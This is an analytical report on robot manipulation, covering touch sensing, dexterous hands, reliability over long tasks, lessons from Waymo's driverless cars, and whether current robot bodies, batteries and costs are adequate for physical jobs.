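These collections are tiny compared with 100,000 hours of video, but even a little touch data seems to help a lot. *SimpleTouch* (2026) adds a touch network to the VLA π0.5. The network starts from an encoder already trained to interpret touch sensors, and during training it also predicts the fingers' next touch readings. With 50 demonstrations of each task, the robot succeeded in 77.5% of attempts at six simulated tasks and 71.3% at four real ones. Those rates were 10.8 and 8.8 percentage points higher than those of a policy first trained on a broad collection of touch recordings.

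General AI models can also use touch. In *GPT-6-Astra Understands Touch and Outperform Vision-Tactile-Language-Action Models*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (October 2026) connected Astra to a simulated gripper with soft gel pads on its fingertips. When something presses on a pad, a sensor measures how deeply the gel dents and which way a pattern of markers shifts. With its weights fixed, Astra first studied 40 demonstrations of each of five tasks from the UniVTAC suite, wrote itself a guide and saved some typical touch readings. It then attempted each task 100 times, moving in short bursts and comparing the readings before and after each burst.

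| Policy | Uses touch | Insertion | Average of five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | no | 25% | 43.0% |
| ACT with a touch encoder | yes | 24% | 53.8% |
| N₀-TWAM | yes | 99% | 84.6% |
| N₀-VTLA | yes | 95% | 96.2% |
| Astra without touch | no | 31% | not tested |
| Astra with touch | yes | 99% | 93.8% |

Despite the paper's title, the best trained policy was slightly better than Astra overall. Comparing Astra with and without touch is more informative, since both versions started from the same 100 positions and used the same controller. A camera can show that a tube is stuck, but often not in which direction. In one attempt without touch, Astra pushed down, withdrew and tried again at almost the same angle until it ran out of steps. With touch, it probed straight down and then to the left, backing off each time because the markers shifted sharply. It met less resistance when it probed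 to the right, and kept going until the tube was in.

This is good evidence for Brooks's view that touch matters, and against his view that robots are far from being able to use it. It also supports his point about putting the signal in a suitable form. ACT, a small imitation-learning policy, inserted the tube no more often with touch than π0.5 did without it. Zhou and colleagues gave Astra the same touch information in different forms, in 100 attempts per condition at five UniVTAC tasks. Astra succeeded in 14% of attempts with vision alone and 16% with touch alone. Adding pictures from the touch sensors to the camera images raised success to 30%, while adding the forces as numbers instead raised it to 50%. Supplying both forms gave 48%. Engineers could not have learned from any amount of video that a language model uses touch information better as numbers than as pictures.

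Not every contact task needs touch. In Wang and colleagues' tests without touch, π0.5 stood a bottle upright every time, but lifted a can only 6% of the time. A simulator can also hide the limits of slow touch by waiting for each decision. Astra takes many seconds per decision. It can still feel its way into a hole, but catching a slipping glass would require a faster system.

### Fingers

Inserting a tube takes precision but only two rigid fingers. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* also tested simulated hands with 22 joints each on ten tasks, such as hanging up a mug, standing an egg upright and putting bread in a slot. The Galbot Team trained π0.5 on 100 demonstrations per task, then tested π0.5, Astra and the two together on five new cases of each task. Scores run from 0 to 100, with partial credit.

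| Task | Astra alone | π0.5 alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving a toy | 22 | 100 | 100 |
| Storing a Mahjong tile | 18 | 48 | 88 |
| Hanging a mug | 4 | 62 | 82 |
| Standing an egg upright | 12 | 6 | 38 |
| Putting bread in a slot | 8 | 10 | 28 |
| Average of all ten tasks | 16.6 | 44.2 | 61.6 |

Astra often failed at the grasp. It closed all its fingers at once and pushed the object away, or lifted it weakly between two fingers. It was much more useful as a supervisor of π0.5. Its corrections made up only 12% of the steps in the combined system and mostly followed a missed grasp, a drop or a bad placement. But when an object fell into a position that was new to π0.5, Astra had to produce a new grasp and often couldn't.

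Zhou and colleagues found a similar weakness on simulated humanoids with many-fingered hands. Astra succeeded in 19% of attempts at tabletop and kitchen tasks, while several policies trained for robot work scored between 37% and 60.5%. Some of this gap may be due to the tasks rather than the hands, but Astra had matched or beaten trained policies on most suites that used simple grippers.

The Galbot Team then removed the need to grasp by starting each test with the object already in the hand. Astra had to turn or shift the object. For comparison, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a separate policy for each test.

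| Movement within the hand | Astra | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a cylinder | on target 0.5% of the time | 76.9% |
| Turning a rectangular block | 4.4% | 63.5% |
| Shifting a cylinder | 1 of 5 attempts | 4 of 5 |
| Shifting and turning it | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The comparison isn't quite even. The trained policies received different information from Astra and chose a movement at every step, while Astra chose one for up to five steps at a time. In the last test, Astra also reached its decision limit after about 7 seconds, while the trained policy had 15, although that policy had already succeeded in four of five attempts within the shorter time. Astra never dropped the block, but it mostly kept its grip and hardly moved its fingers. To turn an object further than the fingers can twist, a hand has to give up part of a secure grip.

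Reinforcement learning can evidently find these movements, as it did with the Rubik's Cube in 2019, but each successful policy was trained on one kind of movement with one kind of object. People switch between such movements without noticing when they do up a button, turn a key and peel an orange. Nobody has yet shown how many of these movements a robot would have to be trained on before it could work out the next one by itself.

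## Reliability over a working day

The second half of premise 4 is that a robot that has learned a task can keep succeeding at it all day. Researchers usually report a success rate over 10 to 100 attempts, and between attempts a person puts the objects back in place. In a job, the robot has to start each task from wherever the last one ended.

### Three numbers for one robot

Suppose a robot unloads dishwashers in a canteen. It handles one item every 30 seconds and gets 99% of them onto the right shelf in one piece, so its success rate per attempt is 99%. A full load has 100 items, and the chance that all of them go well is

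0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

That is its success rate per long task. It makes a mistake about every 50 minutes, so if someone has to fix each one, the time between human interventions is also about 50 minutes. The manufacturer could truthfully advertise any of these figures.

Now allow the robot one second try at each step. Suppose that 90% of its failures are ones it notices and can still reverse, and that the second try is as likely to work as the first. Each step then succeeds with probability

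0.99 + 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.99 ≈ 0.9989,

and the chance of getting through all 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. Halving the number of mistakes, with no second tries, would raise it only to 61%. The table shows how the two kinds of improvement compare.

| Success per step | 100 steps, no second try | Second try after half of failures | Second try after 90% of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 7% | 48% |
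| 99% | 37% | 60% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 95% | 99% |

A robot that fails once in 100 steps but recovers from nine in ten failures is as reliable as one that fails once in 1,000 steps and never recovers. Noticing and undoing mistakes can therefore matter more than avoiding them. Teaching a robot to recover may also take fewer demonstrations, since it can need many more of them to become slightly more precise.

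Unlimited tries would add less than one percentage point to the 90%, because nearly all the remaining failures are ones the robot doesn't notice or can't reverse. The result depends more on the assumption that a second try is as likely to succeed as the first. A lid that jammed once will probably jam again if the robot pushes it the same way. If second tries work only half the time, the 90% falls to 58%.

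### How many robots one person can look after

Robot failures are tolerable in a factory if an attendant is nearby to fix them. Suppose each robot does 60 tasks an hour and each failure takes the attendant five minutes to fix. At a 99% success rate, a robot fails 0.6 times an hour and takes up three minutes of the attendant's time, so one attendant can cover 20 robots. At 95%, it fails three times an hour and takes up 15 minutes, so one attendant can cover only four.

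| Success per task | Average time between rescues | Robots per attendant | Attendant's cost per robot-hour, at $20 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 minutes | 2 | $10 |
| 95% | 20 minutes | 4 | $5 |
| 99% | 1 hour 40 minutes | 20 | $1 |
| 99.9% | 16 hours 40 minutes | 200 | $0.10 |

Raising reliability from 95% to 99% saves $4 an hour per robot, but raising it from 99% to 99.9% saves only another 90 cents. A factory where failures are harmless may have little reason to pay for the second improvement.

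These are best cases because they assume the attendant is busy every minute. Real failures come at irregular times, and a robot that fails while the attendant is rescuing another has to wait. If failures are random and rescues vary in length, about three of the 20 robots will be stopped at any moment, compared with one if help always came immediately.

An attendant who has to travel for half an hour to each rescue can cover only about three robots at 99% reliability. This is a problem for robots in private homes, and a good reason for their makers to rescue them by teleoperation.

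### Mistakes that more tries did not fix

The 90% in the retry calculation was an assumption, and *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* shows why it can fail. In that October 2026 study, three kinds of failure remained even when Astra had demonstrations to study and up to ten times the usual number of steps:

- Astra misjudged whether it had succeeded. When it had to hang up mugs, it saw a handle overlapping a peg in the camera picture and concluded that the mug was hanging. It hadn't checked that the peg went through the handle, and the mug ended up on the table.
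- Some mishaps were irreversible. In a pouring task, the cup tipped over early on. Astra stood it up and went on pouring, but it couldn't get the spilled liquid back, and the attempt failed with most of the allowed steps unused.
- Astra lost progress it had already made. It had put away a laptop and hung a pair of headphones on a stand, then went back to adjust one earcup and pulled the headphones off.

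The retry calculation assumes that a finished step stays finished, so it leaves out lost progress. A task of 100 steps has 4,950 pairs of an earlier step and a later one. If each later step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of spoiling each earlier one, about 39% of tasks would have at least one finished step spoiled.

Noticing a failure can also be harder than it sounds. In work cited by the study, vision-language models judged from pictures whether an assembly step had succeeded. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures they recognised, was at most 60%, and guessing would give 50%. If a model recognised 60% of successes and 60% of failures, and the robot failed once in 100 steps, the model would raise about 40 false alarms for each real failure, and the robot would keep taking apart good work. A dropped towel is much easier to see than a connector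 that is not quite seated, so the 90% may be realistic for tidying but far too high for assembly.

Astra's successful recoveries usually involved a change of method. When it had trouble folding a pair of glasses, it approached them from the side, checked its grip with a small lift and finished folding them. On real robots, however, extra attempts strain the machine. Two of three attempts to insert a plug with one arm ended in a collision fault that Astra couldn't clear. Repeated grasping heated a robot hand to 62 °C, which stopped the attempt, and an overheated torso ended both of a wheeled robot's attempts to collect flowers.

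### Learning from the robot's own attempts

A robot can also make fewer mistakes by practising. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe how Physical Intelligence trained a VLA on a mixture of demonstrations, its own attempts and human corrections. One round of practice works like this:

1. The robot attempts the task many times. A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure, and in some attempts an operator takes over when the robot goes wrong.
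2. A second network, called the value function, learns from these recordings to predict how many steps are left until success. Failed attempts count as a very large number of steps.
3. Software uses the predictions to score each stretch of movement.
4. The VLA trains on all the recordings, good and bad, with a label on each movement that marks its score as positive or negative. When the robot goes to work, its instruction includes the positive label, so it produces the kind of movement that earned good scores.

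The score is called the advantage. For a stretch of N steps it is

A = −N + V(after) − V(before),

where V is minus the predicted number of steps left. Suppose a robot is folding a shirt and the value function predicts 100 more steps. If it predicts 70 after the next 20 steps, the advantage is −20 − 70 + 100 = 10, so the movement saved ten steps. If the shirt slips and the prediction rises to 130, the advantage is −20 − 130 + 100 = −50. The software works out which movements helped, even though the person labelled only the whole attempt.

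Human corrections always get the positive label. Amin and colleagues found them useful for fixing large mistakes, but not for fine details such as speed, because taking over interrupts the robot and even experts do it inconsistently. The robot's own attempts are better for refining those details.

Practice more than doubled successes per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failures. The final success rates were above 90% on everything except the varied laundry. Practice can also correct a particular fault. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, a robot that had often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down folded it correctly 97% of the time. In box assembly, though, successes per hour fell after the first round of practice and doubled only after the second.

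Physical Intelligence also ran the robot as a barista for 13 hours straight, and another robot folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. A 13-hour run can still include failures. A robot that takes 200 seconds per drink, the time limit in the tests, and succeeds 90% of the time would fail on about 23 drinks in 13 hours.

*RL-100* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) reduced failures to zero in its tests with much smaller policies, each trained on one task. The eight tasks included folding towels, unscrewing a nut and loading an orange juicer. Each policy first copied an average of about 115 demonstrations. It then learned by reinforcement, first from batches of its own saved attempts and then from a short period of live practice, during which the researchers updated the policy as new attempts came in. For most tasks, a person pressed a key when the robot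 succeeded, which gave it a reward of 1.

The average success rate was 68% after copying, 92% after learning from saved attempts and 100% after live practice. Collecting all the data for the eight tasks took less than 100 hours. Live practice uses the most resources per attempt, so Lei and colleagues used it last and only to remove rare failures. The finished policies succeeded in all 1,000 attempts across two versions of the controller. One robot then served orange juice to visitors in a shopping mall for about seven hours without a failure.

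General-purpose pre-training seems to reduce how much of this work each task needs. Generalist AI reports that its GEN-1 model needed only about one hour of robot data for each of the tasks on which it reached 99% success. The pre-training data came from people wearing recording devices and included no robots at all. The gain over GEN-0 varied between tasks:

| Task | GEN-0 without pre-training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
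|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

GEN-1 also folded a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for earlier models. A robot that folds boxes at that speed without a pause and fails 1% of the time will fail about every 20 minutes. If each rescue takes five minutes, one attendant could cover only about four such robots. Even with the time lost to rescues, those four would produce roughly four times as many boxes as four robots folding one a minute. A faster robot needs a higher success rate to work unattended for the same length of time.

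### How much a perfect run proves

A run without failures gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. If a robot succeeds in all n trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence.

| Source and task | Successes in a row | Failure rate could still be |
|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues, most tasks, per controller | 50 | 6% |
| Generalist AI, folding T-shirts | 86 | 3.5% |
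| Generalist AI, folding boxes | 200 | 1.5% |
| Lei and colleagues, folding towels | 250 | 1.2% |
| Generalist AI, packing blocks | 1,800 | 0.17% |

A robot with a 1% failure rate would have almost no chance of completing the block-packing run, so the true success rate for this task must be well above 99%. But at 60 tasks an hour, a robot does 480 tasks in an eight-hour day, and with a 0.17% failure rate it would still need help on more than half of its working days. Showing that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 tasks takes about 30,000 successes in a row, or 500 hours of work at the same pace. These estimates hold only if nobody picked the run because it went well, and a company has an obvious reason to publish its best run.

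The reported tasks were also selected. Generalist AI acknowledges that some tasks it tried did not reach 99% success, and that others would need more than 99% to be useful. Lei and colleagues' perfect scores are for conditions similar to those in training. When they changed the conditions without retraining, average success fell to 90%, with 90% for pouring water instead of nuts and 80% for folding a towel of an unfamiliar shape. With a new container to pour into, success was only 60%, even after one to three hours of extra training. Conditions in a home change like this every week, and nobody is there to retrain the robot.

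The success rate also leaves out a lot of human work. For π∗0.6, people labelled attempts, made corrections and reset the scene. Lei and colleagues describe resetting and recovery as practical bottlenecks. An employer who wants robots to keep improving on the job would have to pay for this work or automate it.

A success rate also doesn't measure how bad the failures are. A crooked towel and a broken glass each count as one failure. Generalist AI reports that its models improvise in ways nobody trained, such as reaching for a falling object. This often saves the task, but the company admits that it can also be a liability. A robot that grabs at a falling knife, for example, might injure a person whose hand is nearby.

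### The record of driverless cars

No robot that handles objects has been in public service long enough to show how such problems play out over years, but driverless cars have. Google began its driverless car project in 2009, according to Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. The project became Waymo, which opened its driverless service to the public in October 2020, according to Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, 16 years after the project began. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Baron that freeway driving is "very easy to learn but very hard to master".

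Waymo's cars have a very good safety record on city streets. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The reduction was even larger for crashes with serious injuries, with about three for Waymo's cars compared with the 58 or so that human drivers would have had over the same distance.

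Waymo made these calculations itself, but independent research also found fewer crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, studied about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. According to Auto.cz, the institute found 81% fewer injury crashes. Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the comparison is between new cars with expensive sensors and an average fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. On this view, much of the benefit may come from automatic emergency braking. That would make the figures weaker evidence about the driving software, although passengers are safer either way.

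Waymo needed so many miles because serious crashes are rare. Human drivers in these areas have one about every five million miles. By the 3/n rule, a car would have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that it was better than human drivers. A company that sells household robots will face the same difficulty with rare accidents such as fires or injuries to children, because no test of 50 attempts can measure how often they happen.

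### The freeway ban

Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, where its cars did much worse in one rare situation. In May 2026 the company paused freeway rides because its cars kept driving into construction zones, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that the recall report described more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed work zones. Freeway rides resumed in July (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, 2026). On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into a closed section of Route 101 near San Francisco, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic.

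California barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Waymo then stopped carrying passengers on freeways in every city where it had offered such rides. It kept testing there with people behind the wheel, according to Kelety (2026) in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. Rides on city streets continued.

Waymo says the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they wouldn't have worsened its crash statistics. The state acted because the cars had driven into places where people were working, and had done it again after the company's repairs. A household robot could have the same problem. If its owner finds that it has left a pan on a lit stove, a thousand evenings without incident won't be reassuring, especially if the manufacturer said the last update had fixed that.

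The cars also still get help from people. Waymo (2026) reported about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time in February for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per assistant, although not all the cars are on the road at once. The assistants advise the car instead of steering it. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven firms a US senator questioned disclosed how often assistants step in, so nobody outside the companies can work out the time between interventions. The safety researcher Philip Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026) that the public should therefore judge the car and its assistants as one system. The same standard would suit humanoids whose makers keep operators on call.

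Failures can also happen simultaneously, which the staffing calculation doesn't account for. Waymo's cars have shut down during a power cut in San Francisco, as CBS News reports in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. An attendant who averages one rescue every 100 minutes could still be overwhelmed if all 20 robots stopped in the same minute, perhaps because of a network failure or a faulty update.

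### Cars compared with other robots

Driverless cars could handle ordinary driving years before they could handle enough unusual situations to carry the public, and freeways took even longer. Waymo also opened one area at a time, with people ready to help. Robots in factories and homes may face a similar delay, and they will probably spread one kind of job or building at a time.

In some respects, robots that handle objects have a harder problem than self-driving cars. A car mostly has to avoid touching things, while a household robot has to touch them all day. Every mile a Waymo car drives is also practice at the same job, but a robot's experience of folding shirts is little help in predicting how often it will drop a plate. Someone would have to collect evidence for each kind of work. There's usually no human figure to compare it with, because nobody records small mistakes, such as putting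 a mug down too close to the edge of a table, the way police record crashes.

In other respects, most robots have an easier task than driverless cars. A robot that drops a towel can pick it up, whereas a car can't undo driving into a freeway work zone. A factory can put a fence around an arm, let it stop whenever its confidence is low and send an attendant. Many useful jobs could therefore start at 99% or even 95% reliability, long before a robot is as dependable as a driverless car has to be. This doesn't apply to a robot that carries boiling water past a child or lifts a patient out of bed, because a single failure can do as much harm as a crash.

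## Whether existing robot bodies are good enough

Premise 5 of the extrapolation argument is that the arms, hands and sensors already on sale could do most physical jobs if they had a better policy. The usual evidence is that people have done housework by remotely controlling robots.

### The teleoperation argument

Karol Hausman, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, makes this argument in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*. Robots built more than ten years ago could clean a whole house "if teleoperated", so he concludes that intelligence, not hardware, has always been the bottleneck. He thinks that even simple grippers could have chopped vegetables. Written out, the argument has three premises:

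1. A person driving this robot did the job.
2. The person contributed only decisions. The robot's own motors did the moving, and its own sensors supplied the information.
3. A computer could send the same commands.

If all three are true, the body can do the job and the missing part is control. The third is hard to dispute, because the driver's commands already pass through a computer. The first two need checking in each case.

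### What drivers have managed

Hausman is right about the history. Stanford's *The making of PR1 (aka “Rosie”)* lists films in which the PR1, a prototype from about 2008, unloads a dishwasher, cleans up a room and brings someone a beer. According to another Stanford page, a person was controlling it. Online workers later learned to control its successor, the PR2, well enough to do some cleaning in an office, but IEEE Spectrum reports that people might spend five hours on one task.

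The best recent evidence comes from Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up that began taking bookings for home cleaning in August 2026. Its humanoids load dishwashers, make beds and scrub toilets under the control of a remote driver, according to the Greek outlet Newsit (2026). A reporter from MIT Technology Review who tried the service found the robots thorough and physically capable of cleaning, but slow, according to a summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). On the first visit, the robot struggled on the front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left early. The second visit went better, although the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over. Tau had completed only a couple of hundred cleanings by then. At an hour each, that is about five weeks of full-time work for one human cleaner, which is too little to show much about how the machines wear.

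Other humanoids give similar evidence. Fortune (2025) reports that 1X's NEO did every task in a Wall Street Journal reporter's test under remote control. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) concludes from Tesla's drinks-serving robots that their hardware was good enough for bartending but their software was not.

Every teleoperated demonstration also tests the robot's body. To teach a robot to turn a sock inside out, Physical Intelligence recorded 176 successful examples in about eight hours, according to Understanding AI. The robot's pincers can therefore do the task, but each sock took the human operator nearly three minutes. The trained policies succeeded in 52% of attempts at Benjie Holson's household challenges and took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all of them. Since the human operator was slow too, some of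 that slowness may come from the body or the controls.

### What the test can show

A human driver's failure is weak evidence that a robot's body is inadequate. *SLIM* (2025) compared human drivers with a policy trained by reinforcement learning on the same four-legged robot with an arm. The drivers were slower and less accurate. They lost hold of a cube and ran out of time, or twisted the arm into poses that overloaded its motors or turned the camera upside down. They tired even with a break every half hour, and sometimes triggered the robot's protection against excessive current. Their results alone would have understated what the robot could do. Tau's first visit may be another example, because a co-founder blamed the stalls on overheating in the driver's equipment.

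Poor controls can also make the person driving a robot handle things roughly. *Bimanual Telemanipulation with Force and Haptic Feedback and Predictive Limit Avoidance* (2021) notes that some teleoperation systems send commands but return no sense of force. *Experimental Assessment of Human-Robot Teaming for Multi-Step Remote Manipulation with Expert Operators* (2020) cites a surgical-robotics study that compared four ways of sharing control between person and machine. Direct teleoperation was the fastest, but it applied the most force to the body being examined.

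A driver's success is better evidence, but it can hide faults. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* points out that drivers who stand beside the robot usually watch with their own eyes instead of through its cameras. In that study, Astra had to put a flower in a vase with a single arm, but the wrist camera looked down at the flower and could not see the vase's mouth. Astra dropped the flower beside the vase. On a robot with two arms, it moved the free arm until that arm's camera could see the opening, and then got the flower in. A driver standing in the room would probably have managed with one arm, and nobody would have noticed that the robot needed another camera.

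Tau's driver works from the company's own facility, which avoids this problem. But Mugglehead's *Remote-controlled humanoid robots start cleaning homes in San Francisco* explains that software helps with balance and the motors. The service therefore tests the body together with that software, which is reasonable because the software already exists.

| Result with a human driver | What follows about the body |
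|---|---|
| Success, using only the robot's sensors | It can do that job, at that speed and for that long |
| Success, with the driver watching in person | Its arms and hands are adequate, but its sensors may not be |
| Success in one short session | Its lifespan and running costs are still unknown |
| Failure | The body, the controls or the driver could be at fault |

A robot body can be good enough for a human driver and still be inadequate for existing policies, because people are very good at making do with bad tools. A driver who can't feel a plug can still work out from a slight tilt that it has caught on the rim. A weaker controller may need the body to supply that information, as Astra did when it had to insert a tube. Hausman is probably right that better control would get a lot more out of present robots, but better hardware may sometimes be a cheaper way to get the same result.

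### Four faults and their causes

The overheating and collision faults mentioned earlier, from the October 2026 tests on eight robots, show how bodies and controllers fail together.

| Robot | Job | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tianji M6S, two arms with many-fingered hands | grasping objects | finger joints stalled and the hand reached 62 °C |
| Galaxea R1 Pro, two arms on a wheeled base | putting four flowers in a basket | the torso overheated in both runs, after no flowers and one flower |
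| Franka 3, one arm | folding cloth, inserting a plug | the arm halted when the gripper hit the table or the socket |
| PiPER, one arm | inserting a plug | a joint reported a collision in two of three attempts |

The heat has a simple cause. An electric motor's turning force is roughly proportional to its current I, but the heat in its windings is

P = I²R,

where R is the electrical resistance. A finger that grips twice as hard therefore produces four times the heat, and one that grips 40% harder than necessary produces about twice as much. When a joint stalls, it pushes without moving, and all the electrical power turns into heat. This is also why a robot hand can grip much harder for a few seconds than it can all day.

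Better control would have prevented some of these faults. Astra had chosen the 62 °C safety threshold itself because it had no direct measurement of the load on the fingers. The hands failed to pick up the toy in all three attempts with grasping code that Astra wrote, but succeeded in all three with a script written by a person. By the teleoperation argument, the hands were good enough for the toy, although they managed a bottle only once in three attempts.

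The overheating torso is a more serious problem, and the research team blamed the hardware. Astra's slowness may have contributed, since a robot has to hold itself up while it waits for a decision. On another of the eight robots, a humanoid, Astra spent about 90% of each run thinking. A quicker policy might have moved all four flowers before the torso got too hot. But a robot working an eight-hour shift would have more flowers to move, so its motors would still need a way to lose heat. In FindTube's *Humanoid Robots Are Still a Body Problem with Jerry Pratt (Persona AI)*, Pratt, who works at the humanoid company Persona AI, lists fans, large exposed fins and water cooling as the options. Each adds bulk or parts, and in a kitchen, openings for air would also let in grease.

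The Franka arm's safety feature worked as intended when it halted the arm. But people drag their fingertips along the table without thinking when they pick up thin cloth, and a robot needs a softer arm or a higher force limit to do the same. The PiPER arm's joints restricted the poses from which its camera could have seen the plug's pins. No policy could remove that limit, but an extra camera might have solved the problem.

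Learned policies also put new demands on hardware. The Robot Report describes an argument over mechanical end stops, the solid blocks that keep a joint from turning too far. Some designers would leave them out to save money and weight and let the policy learn the limits. Others object that a policy that sends 50 commands a second and gets 99.99% of them right would still send 18 bad ones an hour, and a single bad command at full force could break the joint or injure somebody.

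### Hands that last

Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* reports that the best robot hands are now at least as dexterous as human hands, but less sensitive. 1X's new hand for NEO can move in 25 independent ways. Alwakeel News' *روبوت Neo يطوّر يدًا روبوتية بقدرات تقترب من اليد البشرية* reports that the hand resists water and dust, and that it is lighter because its motors sit in the arm and move the fingers through artificial tendons.

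Many moving parts mean many things that can break. Most factory grippers have one motor and hardly ever fail, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Tại sao tay robot không thể khéo léo như tay người*. Suppose each motorised joint has a 1% chance of failing in a given month. A simple gripper then fails in 1% of months, but a hand with 25 such joints fails in

1 − 0.99²⁵ ≈ 22%

of them, and a robot with two such hands has a 40% chance of losing at least one. The 1% is invented, but the multiplication applies to any dexterous hand. To be as reliable as the gripper, each of its joints has to be about 25 times as reliable.

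Wear adds up quickly too. A robot that folds a box every 12 seconds, as GEN-1 did, would fold 4,800 in a 16-hour day. If each box takes four grasps, the hand closes about seven million times a year. The American robot maker Reflex wants the wires in its machines to survive at least 20 million bends, Hindustan Times reports, which would be nearly three years of this work at one bend per grasp. That is a reasonable life for a machine, but it is still a target, and few humanoids have worked long enough to check such figures. The research firm Counterpoint reports that more than 60% of robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, data collection or research.

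### Batteries, falls and people nearby

Unitree gives the battery life of its G1 humanoid as about two hours, so an eight-hour shift would take four charges. Figure claims about five hours for its third-generation robot. A larger battery helps less than one might expect, because the robot also has to carry it. Suppose a 60-kilogram robot includes 10 kilograms of battery, runs for five hours and uses power in proportion to its weight. Doubling the battery gives

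5 × 2 × 60/70 ≈ 8.6 hours.

That covers the shift, but the robot now weighs 70 kilograms. Buyers can also swap batteries or own a few spare robots, so battery life mostly adds to the cost and doesn't rule out whole jobs.

The extra weight matters more when a robot works near people. According to Jacobs in *The people building humanoid robots say the hype is running ahead*, Tesla's Optimus weighs 57 kilograms and is 1.73 metres tall. If it toppled and its centre of mass dropped by 0.8 metres, it would release about 450 joules. The wheeled PR2 weighs 200 kilograms, but at its top speed of one metre a second it has only 100 joules of kinetic energy. In CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*, Ken Goldberg also warns of robots thrashing about or pinching people.

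The oldest safety measure for machines is to cut the power, which stops a bench-mounted arm but makes a humanoid collapse. For this reason, the International Organization for Standardization began work on a separate safety standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that need active control to stay upright. Making the robot smaller reduces the danger of a fall, but it also limits the robot's reach. Tau's robot weighs about 35 kilograms, but at 1.32 metres tall it can't reach high shelves.

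### What a body costs

Humanoid prices have fallen quickly. In the mid-2000s, a humanoid for Ludovic Righetti's laboratory at New York University cost around $1 million. An equivalent costs about $50,000 today, according to Hindustan Times. The average price of Unitree's humanoids fell 72% between 2023 and 2025, to 166,400 yuan (roughly $23,000).

Lifespan matters as much as price. CBS News reports that Tau's robots cost $50,000 each. A robot that works 2,000 hours a year costs about $8 an hour before repairs if it lasts three years, and $25 if it lasts one. Tau originally charged $30 for an hour with one robot and now charges $60 for a weekly cleaning with two. If each robot needs its own driver at an assumed $20 an hour, about $10 per robot-hour is left for the machine, its delivery and everything else. The driver is the largest cost in this estimate, which supports Hausman's view of where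 the bottleneck is.

A human cleaner in San Francisco charges about $85 an hour on average, so a robot at $30 an hour would be cheaper if it worked at more than 35% of a person's speed. The sources that call Tau's robots slow don't give their speed. Tau also collects training data on each visit, so it has a reason to charge less than it spends on the cleaning.

Jacobs reports that Ani Kelkar, a partner at the consultancy McKinsey, told the Wall Street Journal that only about $20 of every $100 spent on deploying industrial robots goes on the machine. Most of the rest pays for systems that protect people from it. At that ratio, a $50,000 robot would cost $250,000 to deploy, or about $42 an hour over three years. Lighter humanoids might avoid some of this expense, but only if they prove safe without fences.

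### Does a general worker need a human shape?

The usual case for humanoids is that stairs, door handles and tools already suit human bodies, so a company could add a robot without changing anything else. A newer reason is that a robot shaped like a person can learn more easily from recordings of people. Genesis AI (2026) built a robot hand to match the human one and a sensor glove for recording people at work, and claims that the glove collects data up to five times as efficiently as teleoperation. The company argues that differences between human and robot bodies have always severely limited robots, which is close to the opposite of Hausman's view. Both companies have a commercial interest in the question, since Genesis AI sells hands as well as models, while Physical Intelligence sells models.

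These reasons support human-like reach and perhaps human-like hands, but they give less support for legs. A robot on wheels can enter any building that a wheelchair can, carry a heavier battery than a legged robot, and stay upright when it loses power. Memo, a home robot that TechSpot describes, has wheels and a central column that raises and lowers its two arms, which have pincers. Reflex's robot is similar, but two metres tall. Wheels are less suitable for homes with stairs, although Tau's legged robot had trouble with stairs too. As for hands, Yong-Jae Kim of the robot maker WIRobotics told R&D World that five fingers will be more than some jobs need and that others may need six, eight or ten.

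Bill Ray, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, thinks the human shape misleads buyers. In TechTarget's *Humanoid robots not quite ready for primetime*, he says that people who see a humanoid dance assume it can also climb and throw. He prefers the word "polyfunctional", which describes what a robot can do without specifying its shape.

Amazon has arranged its warehouses so that it doesn't need robots that can walk the aisles. It runs more than a million robots, according to R&D World, and hardly any look human. Many are low, wheeled machines that carry whole shelves to workers who stay in one place. Its Vulcan system, which uses arms with force sensors to move items in and out of storage compartments, handles about three quarters of the item types in its warehouses.

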